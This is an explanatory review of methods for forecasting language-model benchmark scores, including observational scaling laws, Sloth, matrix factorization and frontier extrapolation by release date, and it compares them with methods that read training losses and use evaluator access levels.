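# Forecasting AI capabilities from evaluation results alone, compared with methods that read training losses

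## What a capability forecast predicts, and what insiders and outsiders can see

A capability forecast is a quantitative prediction of how well an AI model will do on a task, made before anyone has trained the model, released it or tested it on that task. The models here are large language models, which produce text one piece at a time and which companies build into chatbots, coding tools and software agents. The forecast is usually a test score, such as 70% on a set of mathematics problems, by a certain date or at a certain model size. Developers want forecasts before they pay for a training run, and governments and outside researchers want them to prepare for what the next models can do.

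A developer can record a model's loss (its error in predicting text) throughout training and can test checkpoints, which are saved versions of the partly trained model. Outsiders mostly see the finished model's test scores and release date. Black-box forecasting uses only test results and public facts such as release dates, while white-box scaling methods use the models' losses, checkpoints or internal activations.

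### From training run to test score

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model processes an enormous amount of text, divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses, and researchers call it validation loss when they measure it on text they held out of training.

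Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this estimate and reports 8.4 × 10²² FLOP for Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The larger Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, belong to the same model family because they have the same developer and training recipe.

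Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then shapes it through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from model size alone. Pretraining loss and pretraining compute both describe the model before these gains, so forecasts based on them can miss some of the improvement. How much they miss depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with the best post-trained models of similar compute. The base models scored close to the best on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but well below them on hard mathematics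 and on following instructions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Scores depend on both the model and elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, agent software and computing budget that testers use to draw out the model's best performance. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple setup. The best public setup known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A forecast of a SWE-bench Verified score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setup.

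### Why forecasters fit an S-shaped curve

A score lies between 0 and 1, and whatever drives it (compute, time, general ability) has no such limits. Extend a straight line far enough and it will predict 110%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a simple picture: a benchmark is too hard for weak models, too easy for strong ones, and in between the score rises roughly in line with ability. Smooth off the corners and the result is a sigmoid. Their formula is

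score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here C is the model's ability rather than compute, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. C is a latent capability, which means it can't be observed directly and is inferred from the model's scores on many benchmarks. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. With α = 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and one four units above scores 98%. The same two-unit gain therefore raises the score by 38 points in the middle of the curve but only 10 near the top.

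Guessing earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%, so Zhang and colleagues let their curve level off above 0% and below 100%.

The flat ends of the sigmoid cause more trouble, because small measurement errors there become large errors in estimated ability. A rise in score from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of ability, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.70. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks yet, so Ho and colleagues suspect that this effect leads them to overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

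The sigmoid is more a convenient choice than an established law. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tried seven ways of transforming scores in a public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with most of its cells empty. Its preferred method for filling the gaps had a median error of 4.63 points with the inverse sigmoid and 4.66 when ranks replaced scores. The choice hardly matters for filling gaps among existing models. It should matter much more when a forecaster extends the curve beyond every model on record, because the forecast then depends mostly on the curve's shape.

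### Three tasks that people confuse

One task is to use everything already known about an existing model to predict its score on a test that nobody has yet run on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 newly released models, revealed five scores for each, and predicted the rest using data from before the release, with a median error of 4.83 points. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) uses no scores at all and has a language model estimate the result from a written description of the task and the setup.

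To predict the performance of a larger model in a known family, the forecaster fits a curve to the smaller members and extends it to more compute. Ruan and colleagues write the standard version as log(E) ≈ β log(C) + α, where E is the model's error, C is its training compute, and α and β are specific to the family. These fits often use three to five models. A similar task is to predict the later part of a training run from its beginning. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first 20% of a run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%.

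The hardest task is to predict the best score that any model will have reached by a future date. The forecaster has no model to test and no training recipe to extrapolate from, and may not know which company will build the top-scoring model. Pimpale and colleagues define the frontier as the models that no earlier release had beaten, fit a trend to them, and extend it. They use release date as a proxy for better algorithms and growing compute, so their forecast assumes that both will continue much as before.

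Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Ruan and colleagues report that they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (working through tasks over many steps) from weaker models, but the prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so it could not have been made before GPT-4 existed. Pimpale and colleagues note the same limitation: methods of this type cannot forecast the performance of a new model family until someone has evaluated members of it. Zhang and colleagues ask what score the best post-trained models reach on a given budget of pretraining compute. Using their answer to forecast scores for a particular date requires an assumption about how much compute developers will be using by then.

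### What each method requires

The methods also differ in how much information and model access the forecaster needs. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of memory-saving pretraining methods, is among the more demanding. It fits a regression on 90 checkpoints to predict average test performance from validation loss and eight other measurements. It also compares models' internal activations on identical inputs, which requires running the models with access to their internals.

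| What the forecaster needs | Example | What it predicts | Available to outsiders for closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Zeng and Papailiopoulos | An existing model's missing scores | Yes, where someone has published scores |
| Scores and release dates | Pimpale and colleagues | The best score at a future date | Yes |
| Scores and estimated training compute | Zhang and colleagues | The score within reach on a given compute budget | Only as an outside estimate |
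| Losses | The standard loss-to-accuracy curve that Hu and colleagues use as a baseline | Accuracy at a given loss | Mostly no |
| Checkpoints or activations | *Beyond Perplexity* | Average test performance of a model in training | No, unless the developer grants access |

The third row used to be easier to fill. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates partly because developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models (the most capable models of their day).

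### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose widening outside evaluators' access to models and distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to the tokens it produced. White-box access includes everything inside the model, including activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the model), and lets the evaluator retrain the model to an objective of their own. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access.

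These levels of access do not match the two kinds of forecasting exactly. Charnock and colleagues count querying a model's training checkpoints as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only answers. But a forecast built on those checkpoints is a white-box scaling method, because it uses results from across the course of training. A black-box forecaster also needs no access to the model if other people publish its scores.

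An outsider could compute a model's loss on a text of their choosing if an interface returned the probability of each token in that text, because the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Getting probabilities only for the model's own answers would not be enough. Companies have a reason to be careful even with those, since outsiders can use them to work out parts of a model's size and architecture.

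This problem largely disappears with open-weight models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the published parameters over any text and compute the loss. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) does this on seven standard collections of text and reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Some developers also publish checkpoints. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses between 61 and 94 of them for each of six models. Apertus 8B comes with checkpoints from across its 15-trillion-token pretraining run, and *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) checks its tools for reading activations on all 32 layers at three of those checkpoints.

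A loss that an outsider computes is not quite the same as the developer's own figure. Model families split text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues get around this by recombining the tokens into whole words. If a developer releases only the post-trained version, the outsider is also measuring a model that further training has already moved away from the pretraining objective. Even so, computing a loss is far more than outsiders can do with most closed models, which they can reach only through an interface that the company controls.

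### "Model-agnostic" is a separate claim

A forecasting method is black-box if it doesn't read training losses, and model-agnostic if one fit works for models of different design and origin. A method can have either property, both or neither, although people sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms.

A curve relating the scores of the Llama 2 models to their compute is black-box because it uses no losses, but its coefficients hold only for Llama 2. Ruan and colleagues' method is black-box and model-agnostic because it uses only public scores and fits one relation between general ability and performance on a target task across many families. Families still differ in how much ability they gain per unit of compute. The classic laws that relate loss to compute are white-box and specific to a training recipe. Hu and colleagues' predictor is white-box but model-agnostic. It needs the probabilities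 a checkpoint assigns to about 256,000 tokens, and they trained it on models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters. They then applied it without refitting to the Pythia family, at up to 12 billion parameters, and to OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has a different kind of architecture. It had the lowest error of all the methods they compared. The standard loss-to-accuracy curves did about four times worse on these unfamiliar models than on new runs of familiar ones.

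So model-agnosticism is something to test, and it comes in degrees.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the evidence on forecasting methods comes from backtests, in which researchers fit a method on earlier or weaker models and score its predictions on later or stronger ones whose results they already have. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting on all the groups before it. Ruan and colleagues split models by scale, fitting on 47 with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and testing on 30 larger ones.

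A backtest is only as reliable as its separation of past from future data. Later data can easily leak into the forecast, for instance if researchers compute their ability measure from all the models before splitting them into earlier and later groups. Both teams took steps to prevent this. Hindsight is harder to remove, because researchers choose the method and the benchmarks after seeing how the field developed.

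A live forecast avoids the problem because its author publishes it before the result exists. Ruan and colleagues also made one, fixing their formulas in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 models released in between. Such cases are uncommon. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that forecasting of human-level AI lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to calibrate forecasters.

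The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. If a forecaster predicts scores of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 for three models, and they score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90, the misses are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. The squares of these misses average 0.015, and the square root of that average is the RMSE, about 0.12. The mean absolute error, a plain average of the misses, is 0.10, and the median error is 0.05. The RMSE is the highest of the three because squaring gives the largest miss most of the weight, while the median would still be 0.05 if that miss were even larger.

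This makes published error figures hard to compare. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few large misses would dominate an average. A median is reasonable for someone deciding whether to run a test, but much less so for someone worried about a sudden jump in capabilities. Pimpale and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.082 for their best method, counting only frontier models. Hu and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points for predicting the rest of a training run after seeing its start. Zhang and colleagues need a different measure because they predict a boundary that 98% of models should fall below. If only 95% of later models do, the coverage error is minus 3 percentage points.

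It also helps to compare a forecast's error with that of a simple guess. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, the models that Hu and colleagues studied score so similarly that always guessing the average from the training data misses by only 2.4 points. A method with an error of 2 points would be hardly better than that guess.

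## The case for predicting from scores across many public models

Researchers usually fit a scaling law by training several models of different sizes with one recipe and extending the trend. Most outsiders can't afford to do that, and the open model families they could use instead typically come in three to five sizes. But hundreds of open models now exist, and public leaderboards hold results for many of them on the same tests. Ruan and colleagues argue that a forecaster can fit a scaling law to these results without training anything. They call this an observational scaling law.

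Pooling scores from many public models saves money. It also covers a wider range of ability than any one family and puts more points along the curve, so a steep but smooth rise is less likely to look like a jump. Fits to a single family are also unreliable. Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from compute within the Qwen1.5 and OPT families separately, and each fit predicted one task well and another badly.

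Pooling scores across model families is difficult because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability in different families. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which was trained on synthetic text, took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and scores 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-2-7B took 72 times as much compute and scores 43.8%. The largest BLOOM model took 330 times as much as Phi-1.5 and scores 30.9%, so a single curve of score against compute can't fit all three. The Phi-1.5 figure excludes the compute used to generate its training text, so its real advantage is smaller.

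The approach rests on the hypothesis that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, but that a given level of ability leads to the same performance on other tasks in every family. If that is true, the forecaster can plot performance against ability instead of compute and put every model on the same curve.

### From a leaderboard to a forecast

This approach starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families and eight standard benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-C), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and common sense in several languages (XWinograd).

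A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so the columns contain much of the same information. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most across models, then another weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. A model's value on the first component, PC1, is essentially the first weighted sum of its scores. PC1 explains nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three components together explain about 97%.

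PC1 is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. PC2 emphasizes mathematics and coding, and PC3 emphasizes mainly programming. Ruan and colleagues also cite two earlier analyses that found a similar structure in other leaderboards. David Ilić explained 85% of performance with a single factor, and Burnell and colleagues explained 82% of the variation with three.

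These percentages are impressive, but they are high partly because of the choice of models. The table includes models from a Pythia with 70 million parameters to a Falcon with 180 billion, and across a range that wide, the strong models beat the weak ones at almost everything. A handful of frontier models from the same year would differ less in overall level, and the leftover variation would probably matter more.

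Compute comes in next, to justify calling this a scaling law. Within a family, the relation is

PC1 ≈ θ log(C) + ν,

where C is training compute and θ and ν are specific to the family. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to PC1. For families with a consistent training recipe, the straight line explains more than 90% of the variation in PC1 (R² above 0.9). The relation generally holds for PC2 and PC3 as well, though less tightly.

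To predict performance on a new task, the forecaster needs scores on that task from some of the models in the table. A regression then finds the weights that best connect the components to those scores:

P = b₁PC1 + b₂PC2 + b₃PC3 + a, and score = σ(P).

P is a single number for how capable a model is at this task, and the sigmoid σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The full version also lets the curve level off slightly above zero, but this was unnecessary for most of the fits.

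Suppose, as an invented example, that only PC1 matters and the regression gives P = 1.5 × PC1 − 2. A model with a PC1 of 1 has P = −0.5 and a predicted score of 0.38. A stronger model with a PC1 of 2.5 has P = 1.75 and a predicted score of 0.85. The forecaster could have fitted the curve only on models near the weaker one and still predicted the stronger one's score, provided the same sigmoid still applies.

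P has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the training compute, C, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question. They fit a line, P = w log(C) + v, to the Llama 2 models alone and solve it for C. To continue the invented example, suppose that line is P = log₁₀(C) − 24. The weaker model is then worth about 3 × 10²³ Llama-2-equivalent FLOP, and the stronger one about 6 × 10²⁵. The actual Llama 2 models stop at 8.4 × 10²³, so the larger figure corresponds to a hypothetical Llama 2 model. It is a convenient label for a level of ability but a poor guide to the compute used to train the stronger model.

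The forecast converts a model's benchmark scores into components, then predicts a score from those components. It doesn't use compute, so the method can make predictions for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed.

### Predicting GPT-4 as an agent

It is unclear whether scores on multiple-choice questions can predict how well a model works through a long task, taking actions and reacting to the results, because the two kinds of task look very different. Ruan and colleagues took two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and gathered ordinary benchmark scores for 27 instruction-tuned models that had results on at least one of them. They then held out the top 10% of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The models left in the fit scored more than 10 points lower.

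They report accurate predictions for the held-out models on both collections. Their published formula for AgentBench shows where the prediction comes from. With every score on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

P = 2.34 MMLU + 0.82 ARC-C + 0.32 HellaSwag + 0.54 Winogrande + 0.60 TruthfulQA − 0.42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37.

The formula gives an AgentBench score between 0.37 and 0.47 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 based on its benchmark scores, depending on the GSM8K score entered. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it gives between 0.06 and 0.09. Most of the gap comes from programming, where GPT-4 scores 87% on HumanEval and the Llama model scores 32%.

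Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability is central to agent performance, and HumanEval gets the largest weight for both collections. The other weights are less trustworthy. MMLU has a large weight for AgentBench and a very small one for AgentBoard, while GSM8K has a slightly negative weight for AgentBench and a strongly positive one for AgentBoard. The two collections may require different skills, but with fewer than 30 models and benchmark scores that rise and fall together, a regression can shift weight from one benchmark to another without changing its predictions much. Adding a few models would probably change these weights.

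The bigger weakness is that the test covers only two models on one collection and one on the other. Ruan and colleagues also tried a harder version on AgentBench, holding out the top 20% instead of 10%. The predictions still followed the trend but were somewhat too low. Underestimates are a problem for anyone using the method to prepare for dangerous capabilities, because they leave people less prepared than they think.

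The open models' input scores came from standard test procedures, but most of the scores for GPT-4 and Claude came from the developers' own reports, because the companies' interfaces did not support those procedures. If a developer used more favourable prompts, its model would look more capable on the easy benchmarks, and the forecast for the hard one would rise too.

### Predicting what chain-of-thought prompting adds

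A test with more models concerns chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Some researchers had argued that this helps only large models and that the benefit can't be predicted from small ones. Ruan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, using their 47 lower-compute models to predict the results of the 30 larger ones. They removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to compute the components, since including it would have made the task trivial.

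They fitted separate curves for three ways of running the test. The plain prompt contains example questions with answers only. The chain-of-thought prompt contains eight examples with worked reasoning. The third version adds self-consistency to chain-of-thought, sampling five chains of reasoning and combining their answers. The fitted formulas give the following scores at two levels of ability.

| How the model answers GSM8K | At the level of Llama-2-7B | At the level of Llama-2-70B |
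|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

On these curves, chain of thought adds about 10 points for the weaker model and 44 for the stronger one, while self-consistency adds little to either. A researcher who tested only small models and assumed a constant gain would badly underestimate how much chain of thought helps stronger models, but could avoid this error by fitting both curves and seeing that they diverge.

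Ruan and colleagues report that these predictions match the larger models well and beat predictions from training compute or model size. They also varied the cutoff between weaker and stronger models, so that the test set ranged from 60% of the models down to 5%. Across that range as a whole, the capability measures kept their advantage on GSM8K. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training compute alone also gave reasonable predictions, though it didn't account for Phi. Ruan and colleagues suggest that compute did well there because averaging over many tasks smooths out the noise.

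All of this concerns fairly simple ways of using a model. Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning and the use of more computation at answering time to future work, and much of the progress since January 2025 has come from those two sources. Because the method uses the finished model's scores, its inputs can reflect improvements from post-training, but only if the old benchmarks register them. A model that already scores 95% on HellaSwag, for example, can gain at most five more points on that benchmark, however much it improves.

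Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on abilities that seem to appear suddenly.

### Choosing twelve models to test

Someone with a new benchmark still has to run it on enough models to fit the curve, and running it on 47 is a lot of work. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a small set that would do nearly as well. Their criterion comes from the statistics of experimental design. For a candidate set M, it calculates

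Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹),

where S is the table of capability components for all the models, S_M is the same table for the candidate set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a linear regression, this quantity is proportional to the expected prediction error across all the models if the forecaster fits only on M. The best set is the one that makes it smallest.

A good set contains weak models, strong models, and models with unusual strengths such as coding, because a fit based on varied models is more stable than one based on similar models. The calculation uses only the components, so the researcher can choose the models before running the new benchmark on any of them.

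With only 21 model families, Ruan and colleagues could try every combination of whole families. On the GSM8K prompting tasks, 12 models chosen this way nearly reproduced the fit from all 47. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 models, though the detailed comparison shows only one random draw. For general use, they recommend 12 models: three Llama 2, two Llama 3, three DeepSeek-Coder and four Falcon. The list is now dated, but they released the code for updating it.

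The most practical argument for using public models is probably that an academic group can often run 12 existing models on its new benchmark, but can't train a family of models to find out how performance on it scales.

### Predicting a larger model from one small relative

The observational method predicts a model's performance on a hard task from its scores on easy ones, so it can't be used on a large model that hasn't been trained yet. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the larger model's performance from a smaller model in the same family.

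Their complaint about earlier methods is that they share either too much or too little between families. A single curve for everyone ignores the differences between Phi and BLOOM. A separate curve for each family needs several models from that family, because both its starting level and its slope are unknown. Sloth (the name comes from "skills scaling laws") gives each family its own starting level and makes all families share the slopes:

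skill = α_f + β₁ log(s) + β₂ log(t) + β₃ log(s) log(t).

Here s is the number of parameters, t is the number of training tokens, and α_f is the family's own intercept. The method uses a few such skills and models each benchmark score by passing a weighted sum of them through an S-shaped curve. The equation's form comes from economics, where it describes how firms turn labour and capital into output. The intercept corresponds to a firm's efficiency and absorbs whatever the equation leaves out, such as data quality and post-training.

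Because the slopes are shared, a forecaster who has learned them from other families needs only one model to estimate a new family's intercept. In another invented example, suppose there is a single skill, which rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in parameters when the number of training tokens is fixed. Family A's 7-billion-parameter model scores 50%, which corresponds to a skill of 0 on a simple sigmoid, so its 70-billion-parameter model should have a skill of 1 and score 73%. Family B's 7-billion-parameter model scores 27%, a skill of −1, so its 70-billion-parameter model should have a skill of 0 and score 50%.

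Sloth keeps model size and training data separate, whereas the classic approach combines them into a single compute figure. The last term lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much data it was trained on. Maia Polo and colleagues motivate this by comparing Pythia, which trained on relatively little text, with Qwen2, which trained on much more. On MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, scores barely improve with model size for Pythia but improve a lot for Qwen2. Some of that contrast may arise because weak models score close to chance whatever their size.

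### How well Sloth predicts

Maia Polo and colleagues collected results on 12 benchmarks for models from 30 families. They left out one family at a time, gave the method only that family's smallest model, and predicted the larger ones. To keep the test honest, they didn't let the base version of a family help to predict its instruction-tuned version, or the reverse. They compared Sloth with these alternatives:

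- a single compute curve for all families, following earlier work by David Owen;
- a compute curve with a shared slope and a separate intercept for each family;
- an adaptation of Ruan's method that first predicts the principal components from compute;
- a version of Sloth that treats every benchmark separately, without shared skills.

Maia Polo and colleagues measured the mean absolute error in percentage points and averaged it over families. Sloth often beat the alternatives, and its errors were similar to or lower than those of the version without shared skills. The pattern held when they revealed the two smallest models instead of one. They describe Sloth's performance as competitive, which seems fair.

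The close result against the version without shared skills suggests that compressing 12 benchmarks into a few skills loses little or no accuracy. The compression also makes the model much smaller. With 30 families and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters to estimate, compared with 396 for the compute curves with separate intercepts. On some benchmarks, even a version of Sloth with one intercept for all families did nearly as well.

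However, this test leaves out one family but not the families released after it, so Sloth may predict a family's large model using slopes learned from later families. The test shows that slopes carry over between families that mostly existed at the same time, but not whether they carry over to the next generation.

Sloth can also forecast scores on tasks outside the leaderboards. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the skills of Llama 3 70B without using its results, then used a separate regression to predict its HumanEval score from those skills. They report decent accuracy for both the base and instruction-tuned versions. In a similar test on AgentBench, they had to drop the family-specific intercepts to avoid overfitting, because few models have results on agent tasks.

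Maia Polo and colleagues also tested whether they could predict how much a model gains from repeated attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so ten attempts at a problem with p = 0.1 give a 65% chance of at least one success. The team used seven models to learn how skills relate to success on individual problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They then predicted how the chance of success rises with k for the largest Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia models in the data, and report that the predictions were accurate. This partly addresses the concern about computation at answering time, although repeated sampling is only one way to use that computation.

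Maia Polo and colleagues are less convincing when they interpret the skills as real abilities. They call the three skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, and find that reasoning depends mostly on model size while knowledge depends on both size and data. Taken literally, this leads to strange training choices. For a budget of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, their method gives 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens to maximise reasoning, but 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens to maximise knowledge. Both token counts are at the limits they set to stay within the observed data. An equation that predicts scores well for the kinds of models people build can still be a poor guide to designs this unusual.

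### Borrowing from recommendation systems

A streaming service can guess whether a viewer will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, treat models as the viewers and tasks as the films. Their table has 72 models and 29 tasks, with scores in 56% of the cells. The simplest version of the method, matrix factorization, gives each model and each task a short list of numbers, fitted so that multiplying a model's list by a task's list reproduces the known scores and predicts the missing ones.

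On scores between 0 and 1, matrix factorization had a mean absolute error of 0.095. A neural network that also used descriptions of the models and tasks reduced the error to 0.079. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that published scores for the same model on the same task typically vary within a range of 0.1 because of differences in prompts, model versions and test samples, so much of the remaining error may come from this variation.

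In a further test on larger models, the collaborative method had a higher squared error than a conventional scaling law when it used no scores from the target model, but a lower error when it used that model's results on two tasks. Running two inexpensive tests could therefore be worthwhile for an outsider with access to a newly released model, but an outsider can't do this when forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet.

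### What is missing for a forecast of the future frontier

Unlike the observational method, Sloth doesn't need scores from the target model. It usually still needs at least one smaller model from the same family, along with the parameter and training token counts for both that model and the target. Developers of open models usually publish these counts, but they are missing from Ruan's table for GPT-4 and Claude.

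Sloth can predict a model's scores before the model exists if Sloth's inputs are available. For example, an outsider can do this when a company has released an 8-billion-parameter model and announced a 400-billion-parameter version with a known amount of training data. But new generations often bring better data, a new architecture or different post-training, and Sloth puts all of those into the family's intercept, which nobody can estimate until the new family has a member to test. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that their most flexible version, which learns the shape of the final curve with a neural network, is not guaranteed to work for models very different from those it was fitted to.

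Both methods can estimate how well a model with certain scores, or of a certain size and family, will do on another task, but not when such a model will arrive. To predict a date, the forecaster also has to assume how quickly the best models' general ability rises over time, which is the rate that forecasts based on release dates extrapolate.

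## The case for extrapolating frontier results by release date

A model's release date is public even when its developer discloses almost nothing else. Developers don't disclose training compute for most frontier models, so forecasters who want to include GPT, Claude and Gemini models must rely mostly on evaluation scores and release dates.

Extrapolating by release date also suits governments and companies, which tend to ask when models will be able to do something. A forecast from compute gives no date by itself.

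Pimpale and colleagues ran the same tests on release date and compute as predictors. They wanted to predict the best score at a given time rather than the average, because the best models determine which work AI can take over and are most likely to bring new risks.

### Picking out the frontier

An ordinary model's release date is a poor guide to its ability. In the table of results that Pimpale and colleagues used, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were both released in September 2024, but they score 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro. Llama-2-7B-chat, released 14 months earlier, also scores 17%. Developers keep releasing small models alongside their best ones, so a trend fitted to all models would partly reflect the mix of sizes.

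Pimpale and colleagues keep only the models that no earlier release had beaten on the measure being forecast. When the input is compute instead of release date, they keep the models that no model with less compute had beaten. On MMLU-Pro, the record rises from 21% for Vicuna-7B in March 2023 to 41% for Yi-34B-Chat in November 2023, 52% for Llama-3-70B in April 2024 and 56% for Qwen2.5-72B. Only about nine of the 38 models in the backtest are on this frontier.

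The rule drops scores that are too low, since an earlier model has already done better. For example, the table lists Qwen2.5-72B at 1% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where its predecessor has 38%. That looks more like a problem with the answer format than a real decline, and it doesn't affect the frontier. But a score that is too high stays on the frontier and can keep later, more accurate scores off it.

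Even assigning a release date takes some judgement. Pimpale and colleagues' data on agents lists the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo under November 2023, when OpenAI announced the first model of that name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, dates the same version to April 2024. The five-month difference matters because the whole record covers only a few years.

### Six routes from an input to a score

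All six methods that Pimpale and colleagues compared start from one input, x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. Two of them go directly from the input to the score, fitting

score = σ(ax + b)

to the frontier models on the benchmark. Here a sets how quickly the score rises, and a and b together determine where it passes 50%.

The other four go through a measure of general ability, z:

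z = cx + d, and then score = σ(ez + f).

The forecaster uses a straight line to predict the ability of the best models at a future date, then a sigmoid to convert that ability into a score. The method can use either of two inputs with either of two measures of ability, which gives four combinations.

One measure is PC-1, the principal component that Ruan and colleagues interpreted as general capability. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The site calculates ratings from these choices, much as chess federations do from game results.

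Computing PC-1 requires running every model on the same benchmarks, and it stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. Elo has no ceiling, and almost every publicly available frontier model has a rating, but a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. A forecast of 1500 Elo for next year therefore means 1500 on today's scale, which may differ from the number the website shows by then. The two measures are also not interchangeable, since the squared correlation between them (R²) is 0.74.

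Compute needed some preparation. Developers often train a small model on much more text than would be the best use of the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Pimpale and colleagues corrected for this with a published scaling law that estimates loss from the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. They calculated each model's expected loss, then replaced its actual compute with the smallest amount that could reach the same loss under this law. The method is still black-box, since the loss comes from a formula and not from anyone's training records. But it needs N and D, which makes it even harder to use on closed models.

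### Why the two steps use different models

Pimpale and colleagues fit the line from date to ability on frontier models only, but they fit the sigmoid from ability to score on all models. They reason that a frontier model and an ordinary model with the same general ability should get about the same score. If so, a small model released late doesn't help estimate the rate of progress, but it still shows what score goes with its level of ability.

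The main attraction of the two-step methods is that the forecaster can use every model to fit the S-curve, then use only the frontier models to fit a straight line, which is easier. A direct fit has to estimate both the speed and the position of the S-curve from a few record-setting models, perhaps before any of them has reached the steep part. On the frontier models, straight lines from date or compute to either measure of ability had an R² above 0.91.

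Suppose, as an invented example, that the best Elo rating is 1300 today and rises by 100 a year, and that the curve for some benchmark is

score = σ(0.01 × (Elo − 1350)).

The best model today has a predicted score of σ(−0.5), or 0.38. In a year its successor has an Elo of 1400 and a score of 0.62, and in two years an Elo of 1500 and a score of 0.82. Ability rises by the same amount each year, but the score rises by 24 points in the first year, 20 in the second, and would rise by only 10 or 11 in the third. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give a predicted score above 1 by the third year.

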